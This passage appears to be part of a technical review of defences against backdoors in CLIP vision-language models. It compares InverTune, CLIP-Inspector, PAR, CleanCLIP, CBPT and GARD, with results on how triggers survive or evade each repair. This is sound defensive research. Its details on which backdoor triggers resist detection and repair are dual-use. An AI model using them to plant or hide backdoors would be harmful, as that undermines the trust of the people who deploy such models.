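InverTune still needs a list of candidate classes, and uses ImageNet's 1,000. It makes one pattern for the whole list instead of one per class, so a longer list would add little computation. Sun and colleagues argue that if the real target isn't on the list, a class with a similar meaning probably is.

Sun and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the later steps the wrong class. With "agaric" in place of "mushroom", the attack succeeded 0.97% of the time after the repair, compared with 0.49% for the correct class. With "bee", it still succeeded 78.9% of the time. A closely related class is apparently good enough, at least in this case. But ImageNet consists mostly of animals and objects, and an attacker could choose a company or a named person as the target. They didn't test a target that was missing from the list.

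The counts without the adversarial pattern also show problems with clean performance that average accuracy would hide. A sample of 50,000 ImageNet images should contain about 50 photos of mushrooms. The BadCLIP model labelled only 6 images "mushroom", so it recognised at most about one real mushroom in eight. The BadEncoder model gave that label to 422 images, and well over 300 of them must have been wrong.

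These counts don't prove that the backdoors caused the errors, because there is no matching count for the original CLIP. That model may already have preferred "agaric", a label the BadCLIP model used 67 times, for many of these photos. The BadNets, Blended and WaNet models labelled only 18 images "mushroom", which could mean the class was difficult to begin with.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Once InverTune has a target text $t^*$, it searches for a mask $a$ and a pattern $P$, which it combines with clean images in the same way as DECREE. The loss has four terms:

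$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(\hat{x},t^*)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{s(\hat{x},t_c)/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = \lVert \hat{u} - u\rVert,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = 1 - \text{SSIM}(\hat{x},x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i,j} |a_{ij}|.$$

The search minimises their weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}.$$

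The first term is the explicit contrastive form of the alignment objective, which attackers also use. The second penalises the distance between the embeddings of the altered image, $\hat{u}$, and the original, $u$. The third keeps the two images looking alike, using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images. The last term keeps the mask small.

Sun and colleagues compared each reconstructed trigger's attack success rate with that of the attacker's own trigger. The last column shows the results when they set the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ to zero.

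| Attack | Attacker's trigger (%) | Reconstructed trigger (%) | Reconstructed without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73 | 83.73 | 86.63 |
| Blended | 96.35 | 90.21 | 24.97 |
| SIG | 82.57 | 76.38 | 10.05 |
| WaNet | 96.18 | 90.81 | 37.33 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 75.58 | 57.99 |
| BadCLIP | 98.36 | 89.72 | 46.86 |

With all four terms, the reconstructed triggers' success rates came within 9 percentage points of the originals'. In the clean CLIP model, the same procedure produced triggers that worked 0.06% of the time for "wool" and 0.17% for "desktop computer". The high rates in the table therefore seem to depend on the backdoors. This won't hold for every search, since Huang and colleagues' search reached 45% for an ordinary class. The result probably depends in part on how tightly the search restricts the pattern.

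For the three attacks with a patch in the bottom-right corner, including BadCLIP, the reconstructed pattern appeared in that corner too. DECREE's pattern for BadCLIP was scattered over the whole image. The two tests used different BadCLIP models and different penalties, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that BadCLIP's trigger is much easier to find when the search is aimed at the target text.

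Sun and colleagues also tested InverTune against two attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. InverTune identified the target in both cases, and the reconstructed triggers worked 95.8% and 63.5% of the time.

### What the embedding term does

The purpose of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ is less clear than that of the other terms. Sun and colleagues say it stops triggered images from shifting too far toward the target text, which preserves the structure of the embedding space and protects generalisation. This sounds like a claim that too much alignment would harm clean performance.

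However, the model is frozen at this stage. The search changes only the mask and the pattern, so the embeddings of clean images and texts stay the same. The term can affect clean performance only later, if it helps find a trigger that leads to a less damaging repair. "Generalisation" might also mean that the trigger works on images not used in the search, which would be a different benefit.

The formula doesn't include the target text either. It penalises movement in any direction away from the original embedding. Raising an image's similarity with a text by 0.09 requires moving the image's embedding by at least 0.09, because the text embedding has length one. Real triggers can move it much further, by about 1.27 in Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model. The penalty therefore favours patterns that raise similarity with the target text while changing the image embedding little in other ways,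 even if the attacker's trigger doesn't work that way.

The 2025 preprint of InverTune varied the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ but never set it to zero, and it reported only the reconstructed trigger's success rate. The version published at the NDSS security conference in 2026 added a test without the term, shown in the last column of the table. The success rate fell by 18 to 66 percentage points for five of the six attacks and rose by 3 for BadNets. Too much weight also lowered the success rate, to only 57% for BadCLIP at ten times the usual weight.

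There is now direct evidence that the term helps the search find an effective trigger, but Sun and colleagues' reason for including it remains untested. A test would repair models using triggers found with and without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ and compare their clean accuracy. Neither version reports this comparison. They also don't report how similar the reconstructed triggered images are to the target text, so we don't know whether leaving the term out causes an excessive shift.

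Oddly, a penalty on moving the embedding makes a trigger more effective. The temperature may be part of the reason. InverTune uses 0.07 in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, while trained CLIP models have a temperature of about 0.01. With 999 equally similar rival texts and a margin of 0.15, the contrastive pull is only 0.03% of its maximum at a temperature of 0.01, but 99% at 0.07. The alignment term therefore keeps pulling at almost full strength long after the label has changed. InverTune's search could plausibly shift the embedding too far as a result, though this would be caused by the defender's loss rather than the backdoor.

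It also means that the search gains about as much from pushing an already mislabelled image further as from changing the label of another one. Average similarity could then rise while the success rate stays low. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ may counteract this by penalizing large movements. If so, a lower temperature might have the same effect, but Sun and colleagues didn't vary the temperature.

### CLIP-Inspector: when the text moves

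Both DECREE and InverTune look for a backdoor in the image encoder. Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP puts the backdoor in the prompt generator instead, so DECREE would inspect an unmodified encoder. BadCLIP's trigger barely changes the image embedding and works mainly by moving the target class's text embedding.

*CLIP-Inspector* tests for this kind of attack. A model with tuned prompts normally comes with a list of classes, so a defender can go back to checking them one by one. For each class $c$, the method looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ that gives the class the largest possible average margin:

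$$\max_{\delta}\ \operatorname*{average}_{x}\Big[s(x+\delta,\,t_c) - \max_{k\neq c} s(x+\delta,\,t_k)\Big].$$

The model generates new texts for each altered image, so the search can exploit changes in either the image or the texts. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photos that show none of the candidate classes.

A backdoored class should stand out in two ways: its pattern works on most images, and the search finds it quickly. The method combines them in the score

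$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for all classes, and the loss is the negative of the margin, averaged over the search. It then standardises these scores across the classes and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

The tests covered 50 models, with one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of them correctly and had an AUROC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same task, scored 0.495, which is no better than guessing. Pixel Backdoor, a similar method, scored 0.687. CLIP-Inspector identified the correct target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored models.

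Keeping the pattern faint seems to be essential for telling backdoored models from clean ones. *CLIP-Inspector* reports that on Caltech-101, Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked more than 99% of the time in both the clean model and the backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse therefore had to rely on the patterns' size, which didn't separate the models well. CLIP-Inspector's patterns for the target class worked 73% to 99% of the time in the backdoored models, but its pattern for the same class in the clean model worked only 7.5% of the time.

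The highest score averaged 0.74 for clean models and 5.3 to 6.1 for the four attacks, where the maximum possible with 50 classes is about 7. The threshold of 2 still looks low for that many classes, because if a clean model's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two thirds of the time. An extra rule may explain the low average for clean models. In one test, the method disregarded a score because the reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time.

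CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, a classifier of aircraft types, so its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The two backdoors it missed were in models that classified textures and satellite images. All three tasks have classes that are hard to tell apart, which makes a suspicious class stand out less.

A smaller test covered backdoors in the image encoder itself. The researchers fine-tuned the whole CLIP model, without a prompt generator, using three triggers: random noise, a triangle and written text. CLIP-Inspector found the target class each time, with scores of 6.15, 5.93 and 4.38. The reconstructed triggers worked 98.8%, 96.9% and 62.4% of the time.

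This suggests that a search based on margins can find the implanted alignment whether the image or the text moves. But three models is a small sample, and none had a trigger like the one in Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, which is optimised to match the target text. The candidate list also included the real target class. That is a reasonable assumption for a prompt-tuned model, but with a general-purpose CLIP model, the defender would again have to guess which texts to check.

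## Removing the alignment and what removal costs

A defender who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Most repairs train the model further on data assumed to be clean, but they differ in which parts of the model they change. The table covers five repairs, including PAR (Perturb and Recover), from Singh and colleagues, and CBPT (Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning), from Kong and colleagues. The last column gives the typical amount of data each repair used in tests.

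| Repair | What it changes | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Both encoders | 100,000 captioned images |
| CleanCLIP | Both encoders | 100,000 captioned images |
| PAR | Both encoders | 250,000 captioned images |
| InverTune | Selected neurons in the image encoder | 50,000 ImageNet images |
| CBPT | The class prompts | 16 labelled images per class |

### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

The simplest way to remove the backdoor is to continue CLIP's ordinary training on clean image-text pairs. This often works poorly because the clean data contain no triggered images, so the contrastive loss does not directly lower the similarity between triggered images and the target text. The backdoor weakens only if updates from the clean pairs happen to disrupt it. In the models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, a visible patch still worked 99.8% of the time after this fine-tuning.

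CleanCLIP also pulls the embedding of each image and caption toward that of an altered copy. If the alterations resemble what a trigger does to an image, the encoder learns to give the image nearly the same embedding with and without the trigger. In the same models, CleanCLIP cut the patch's success rate to 10.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 19.1% to 18.1%. Using only these within-modality losses cut the success rate to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 13.1%, because nothing kept images matched with their captions. For a blended pattern, CleanCLIP reduced the average squared distance between a photo's clean and triggered embeddings from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a clean model.

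Singh and colleagues found that CleanCLIP's success depends on the trigger. Earlier tests used random noise, which may resemble CleanCLIP's alterations, so they tried stripes, triangles and written text. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 14.5% for a random-noise patch, but only from 99.8% to 62.3% for a striped patch. Giving the within-modality losses up to 1,000 times their usual weight hardly helped.

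They then added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations. This lowered the success rate after repair from 61.8% to 0.1% for a faint stripe pattern, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for a text watermark. CleanCLIP evidently works much better on triggers that resemble its alterations, but a defender doesn't know the trigger in advance.

A higher learning rate reduced the striped patch's attack success rate to 16.8%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues concluded that the backdoor disappears when training moves the model far enough from its poisoned state, regardless of which loss is added.

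### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

PAR makes that movement an explicit goal. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and measures how far the embeddings have moved from it. For a batch of $N$ clean pairs, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the image and text embeddings in the model under repair, and $u_i^P$ and $v_i^P$ those in the frozen copy. The average squared distances are

$$D_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert u_i - u_i^P\rVert^2, \qquad D_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert v_i - v_i^P\rVert^2,$$

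and Singh and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[D_I \le \kappa]\,D_I + \mathbb{1}[D_T \le \kappa]\,D_T\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss, $\kappa$ is a threshold, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the full objective increases the distance from the poisoned model. Once a distance exceeds $\kappa$, its term becomes zero, and the contrastive loss restores the match between images and texts.

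The threshold was 2.15 in the main tests. A squared distance of 2.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.075, so an image's new embedding is typically at slightly more than a right angle to its old one. This need not ruin the model, because CLIP's predictions depend only on similarities between images and texts. If a rotation $R$ turned all the embeddings together, every similarity would stay the same:

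$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u\cdot v.$$

But such a rotation would also preserve the backdoor, so a large distance from the poisoned model doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The evidence for PAR is therefore experimental.

PAR reduced the success rate of Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP attack on a ResNet-50 from 98.8% to 30.4%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 40.1%. Clean accuracy was 53.4% with PAR and 53.8% with CleanCLIP. On a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32), the attack success rates were nearly equal, at 18.2% with PAR and 19.6% with CleanCLIP. PAR had a much larger advantage on some structured triggers. On the ResNet, it cut the success rate of the faint stripe pattern to 0.1%, although the striped patch still worked 42.4% of the time.

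The 2026 version of the paper also covers SigLIP, a related family of models whose loss is computed separately for each image-text pair. The retrieval column gives the share of clean MSCOCO images whose correct caption was among the five best matches.

| Trigger on SigLIP | Repair | ImageNet CA (%) | ImageNet ASR (%) | COCO retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | None | 74.7 | 99.4 | 85.1 |
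| Text watermark | CleanCLIP | 68.4 | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Text watermark | PAR | 69.3 | 30.9 | 72.7 |
| Striped patch | None | 74.8 | 99.8 | 85.0 |
| Striped patch | CleanCLIP | 70.2 | 56.8 | 80.4 |
| Striped patch | PAR | 70.1 | 36.6 | 74.4 |

On ImageNet, PAR removed more of the backdoor than CleanCLIP and reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. But it reduced retrieval performance by 11 to 12 points, more than twice as much as CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues chose the SigLIP threshold without a search, so a better setting may exist.

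PAR can also use synthetic data, made by generating images from captions. For the striped patch on ViT-B/32, 250,000 real pairs left an attack success rate of 50.1% and a clean accuracy of 54.4%. The same number of synthetic pairs lowered the success rate to 15.9%, with a clean accuracy of 50.0%, and 500,000 lowered it to 3.7%, with a clean accuracy of 48.0%. Retrieval on MSCOCO stayed between 69% and 71%. Synthetic pairs can therefore replace real ones, but clean accuracy on ImageNet is 4 to 6 points lower.

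A defender who uses real data has to trust that the data are clean. When Singh and colleagues put 50 poisoned pairs among the 250,000, the faint stripe pattern had a success rate of 10.7% after PAR, instead of 0.1%.

### InverTune: tuning selected neurons

InverTune's repair starts from the trigger it has reconstructed by trigger inversion. Sun and colleagues pass clean images through the image encoder with and without that trigger and find the layers whose average activations change most. Within those layers, they group neurons by how they respond to the trigger, select the sensitive ones, and train only those. If $K$ is the set of selected neurons, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ the image $x$ with the reconstructed trigger, the losses are

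$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \sum_{i\in K}\lVert a_i(x) - a_i(\tilde{x})\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}} = \big(s(x,t) - s_0(x,t)\big)^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}},$$

where $s_0$ is the similarity in the model before the repair. The first loss makes the selected neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one. The second, the preservation term, keeps clean images as similar to their texts as they were.

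When Sun and colleagues removed the preservation term by setting $\beta$ to zero, the attack success rate on a BadCLIP model fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This can happen because neurons that give the same output for every image satisfy the activation loss perfectly. Too much preservation weakens the repair. Raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 1 increased the attack success rate from 1.56% to 5.86%. Sun and colleagues chose a value of 0.5.

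Removing the backdoor also depends on the reconstructed trigger. Another test of InverTune skipped the reconstruction and tuned the neurons with the universal adversarial pattern that the method uses to identify the target. BadCLIP still succeeded 54.3% of the time, and the blended-pattern attack 89.9%.

### The repairs compared on one attack

Results from different papers are a poor basis for ranking repairs. After CleanCLIP was applied to a ResNet-50 backdoored with Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, the attack still succeeded 94.4% of the time in Kong and colleagues' tests, 89.6% in Liang and colleagues' own, 75.2% in Sun and colleagues' and 40.1% in Singh and colleagues'. Liang's and Singh's groups repaired the same published model and ended with nearly the same clean accuracy, but Singh's group had tuned CleanCLIP's training settings and used more clean data.

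Sun and colleagues ran all the repairs in the next table on one BadCLIP model, with "mushroom" as the target. CleanerCLIP is a variant of CleanCLIP with more carefully altered captions. Retrieval is measured over the ten best matches.

| Repair | ImageNet CA (%) | ImageNet ASR (%) | COCO retrieval (%) | COCO ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.32 | 98.36 | 71.32 | 99.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.16 | 86.03 | 68.25 | 88.54 |
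| CleanCLIP | 54.18 | 75.17 | 66.53 | 84.55 |
| CleanerCLIP | 51.74 | 21.16 | 65.21 | 30.41 |
| PAR | 50.95 | 17.78 | 65.73 | 16.47 |
| InverTune | 55.25 | 0.49 | 69.58 | 0.68 |

Among the repairs that train both encoders, those that removed more of the backdoor also lost more clean accuracy. InverTune removed more of the backdoor than they did and lost less clean accuracy. It used ImageNet images, while the others used captioned images from CC3M, and this could have helped its ImageNet accuracy. But it also kept the most retrieval accuracy on MSCOCO, so using ImageNet images doesn't explain the whole advantage.

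The ranking of the other repairs is less stable. On ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues found that BadCLIP still had a success rate of 76.4% after PAR, while Singh and colleagues measured 18.2% with the same type of encoder. The two groups made their own backdoored models, so how well PAR works may depend heavily on details of the attack. Even within one set of tests, the attack's success rate after PAR was 11.7% when the target was "ski" and 36.1% when it was "lemon", while after InverTune it was between 1% and 2% for both.

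InverTune's repair depends on identifying the right target class. When Wang and colleagues tested it on BadVision, an attack with an optimised trigger spread over the whole image, InverTune identified the wrong class and the repair failed.

Their own method, GARD, doesn't look for a target. It alters each clean image in two ways, with a faint pattern over the whole image and with a patch, and optimises both to move the embedding as far as possible. It then trains the model to bring the altered image's embedding back to the clean one. With $\tilde{u}$ for the altered image's embedding and $u$ for the clean image's, which training treats as fixed, the loss for each alteration is

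$$1 - \tilde{u}\cdot u.$$

An ordinary contrastive loss on clean pairs preserves the match with text.

The patch doesn't have to match the real trigger. In one BadCLIP model, the trigger was in a corner, and Wang and colleagues optimised a larger patch at the centre of the image. This patch still raised the probability of "mushroom", the attacker's target, more on average than that of any other class.

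GARD brought the success rate of all six attacks below 1% on both encoders tested. Fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune each failed on at least one attack. GARD's result seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that adversarial patterns are a poor substitute for a reconstructed trigger. The results may differ because GARD keeps making new patterns in two shapes as the model changes, whereas Sun and colleagues used a single pattern for all images.

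Other repairs edit the weights directly. Abdelraheem and colleagues subtract the trigger's direction from the weights, but they need triggered examples to find it, so the method suits a defender who already knows the trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) instead estimates the affected directions with a stand-in for the clean model. On a large CLIP model, it reduced a plain patch's success rate from 95.3% to 0%, while clean accuracy went from 70.7% to 70.9%. This result is promising, but it covers only a single, easy attack on CLIP.

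### CBPT: new prompts for a backdoored model

CBPT leaves both encoders unchanged. Kong and colleagues replace the words around each class name with a separate set of vectors learned from labelled images. Because the image encoder places triggered images apart from real banana photos, a new prompt can match the photos without matching the triggered images.

The defender doesn't have triggered images, so CBPT makes substitutes. For an image $x$ of class $c$, it takes the best-matching wrong class, $c'$, as a guess at the target. It then searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that moves the image's embedding away from the original and toward a photo of class $c'$. With $\tilde{x} = x+\delta$ and $n$ classes, the losses for learning the prompts are

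$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bn}} = -\log p(c\mid x) - \alpha\log p(c\mid\tilde{x}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big(1 - p(c'\mid\tilde{x})\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = p(c\mid x)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\big(p(k\mid x) - p(k\mid\tilde{x})\big)^2,$$

and CBPT minimises $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{bn}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$. The first loss rewards the correct label for both versions of the image. The second lowers the probability of the suspected target for the altered version. The third keeps the two sets of class probabilities alike, and counts most when the model is confident of the right answer for the clean image.

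On a BadCLIP model, CBPT reduced the attack success rate from 98.81% to 0.54%, and clean accuracy rose from 58.72% to 59.18%. CBPT learned its prompts from 16,000 labelled ImageNet images, 16 for each of the 1,000 classes in the test. Labelled examples can raise accuracy on those classes whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the increase may mask accuracy lost in removing the backdoor. For the same reason, CBPT's 4-point lead over InverTune, which scored 55.25%, does not show that CBPT preserves that much more accuracy.

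The results for different prompt lengths suggest that removing more of the backdoor lowers clean accuracy. With one learned vector per class, clean accuracy was 60.15% and the attack success rate was 3.42%. With sixteen, they were 55.78% and 0.44%. A fair baseline would be a clean CLIP model with prompts learned from the same images.

The repair also covers only the classes on the list. The encoders are unchanged, so anyone who returns to a prompt like "a photo of a banana", or searches a set of captions, is still using the backdoored model. CBPT suits a developer who needs one fixed classifier, but it doesn't restore CLIP as a general-purpose model.

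Zhang, He and colleagues' visual prompt tuning also needs labels for a fixed task, but it changes the image side. It freezes the original weights of a Vision Transformer and adds learned vectors to the inputs of the later layers. The loss rewards correct classification and, somewhat like PAR, penalises similarity to the backdoored model's features. The method cut BadCLIP's success rate from 99.83% to 2.76%, while clean accuracy rose slightly from 61.33% to 61.81%. A linear probe on the same backdoored encoder still gave the target label to 99.70% of triggered images, so labels alone would not have been enough.

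### What the same repairs cost a clean model

A repaired model usually scores several points below the original CLIP, but so did the clean model that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean pairs. The table adds their result for CleanCLIP on a clean model and Singh and colleagues' result for PAR, with ImageNet accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Repair | Clean CLIP: before → after (%) | BadCLIP model: before → after (%) |
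|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.69 → 55.38 | 58.60 → 54.50 |
| CleanCLIP | 59.69 → 55.44 | 58.60 → 53.98 |
| PAR | 59.6 → 54.3 | 58.6 → 53.4 |

The clean model lost 4.3, 4.3 and 5.3 points, and the backdoored model lost 4.1, 4.6 and 5.2, so these repairs lower performance by about the same amount whether or not there is a backdoor to remove. The repair therefore causes most of the gap between a repaired model and the original CLIP. The remaining point or so was lost before the repair began.

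This is probably because the repairs train on a narrow sample. A few hundred thousand pairs from one dataset can overwrite some of what CLIP learned from 400 million. When Liang and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with another set of captioned photos, SBU Captions, the BadCLIP model's accuracy dropped to 49.5% instead of 54.0%, and the attack still worked 87.2% of the time.

Repairing every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore reduce clean accuracy, and repeated repairs can reduce it further. Singh and colleagues put a backdoor back into a model that PAR had already cleaned, then used PAR again. The attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 53.7% to 48.2%. They ran this test to check whether the second repair would bring back the original backdoored model, which might have satisfied PAR's loss because it differed from the newly poisoned one. PAR did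 not return to the original backdoored model.

The main results for InverTune and CBPT include no matching controls. InverTune's 3-point loss also seems to result from the repair, but that is an inference from the other methods.

### What a low success rate leaves open

After a repair, researchers measure attack success with the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. The defender can test a reconstructed trigger and measure clean accuracy, but neither check rules out another trigger. CleanCLIP's results on noise and stripes show how much the outcome can vary between patterns of the same size. InverTune selects only one target class, so a second backdoor with a different target could survive unless the defender repeats the search.

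The success rate counts only cases where the target ranks first, and a trigger can hurt performance even when the target doesn't. After PAR, the faint stripe pattern produced the target label on ImageNet 0.1% of the time. But when Singh and colleagues used triggered images to search MSCOCO captions, the correct caption ranked first for 27.9% of them, up from 0.9% before the repair, compared with 44.0% for clean images. The pattern would probably make some images harder for a clean model too, so the backdoor may not account for the whole remaining gap.

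Changing the prompt or the classifier can also change the attack's success rate. Niu and colleagues' experiments with class descriptions showed that an attack can work with one wording and fail with another, so a low success rate with the standard prompts doesn't establish a low rate with others. For BadCLIP after CleanCLIP, Liang and colleagues measured a success rate of 89.6% with zero-shot classification and 66.4% with a linear probe.

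We also can't tell from a low success rate whether the target text's embedding is back where it was before the attack. InverTune selects neurons that respond to an image trigger. These neurons can only be in the image encoder, so the text embeddings stay as the attacker left them. Its preservation term also ties clean similarities to those of the backdoored model, so if the attack had made the model worse at recognising mushrooms, the repair would tend to keep that fault. CBPT bypasses the old prompts without correcting the text encoder.

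PAR moves all the embeddings, so the target text's distance from its original position would not be very informative. A better test would compare the target text's similarities with clean images in the original, backdoored and repaired models.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) examines whether average accuracy shows that a model's clean performance survived a repair. It tests six general repair methods, comparing each model's performance after the repair with its performance just before. This comparison can reveal damage done by the repair, but researchers would also need the model from before the attack to find damage that the backdoor had already done to the target class.
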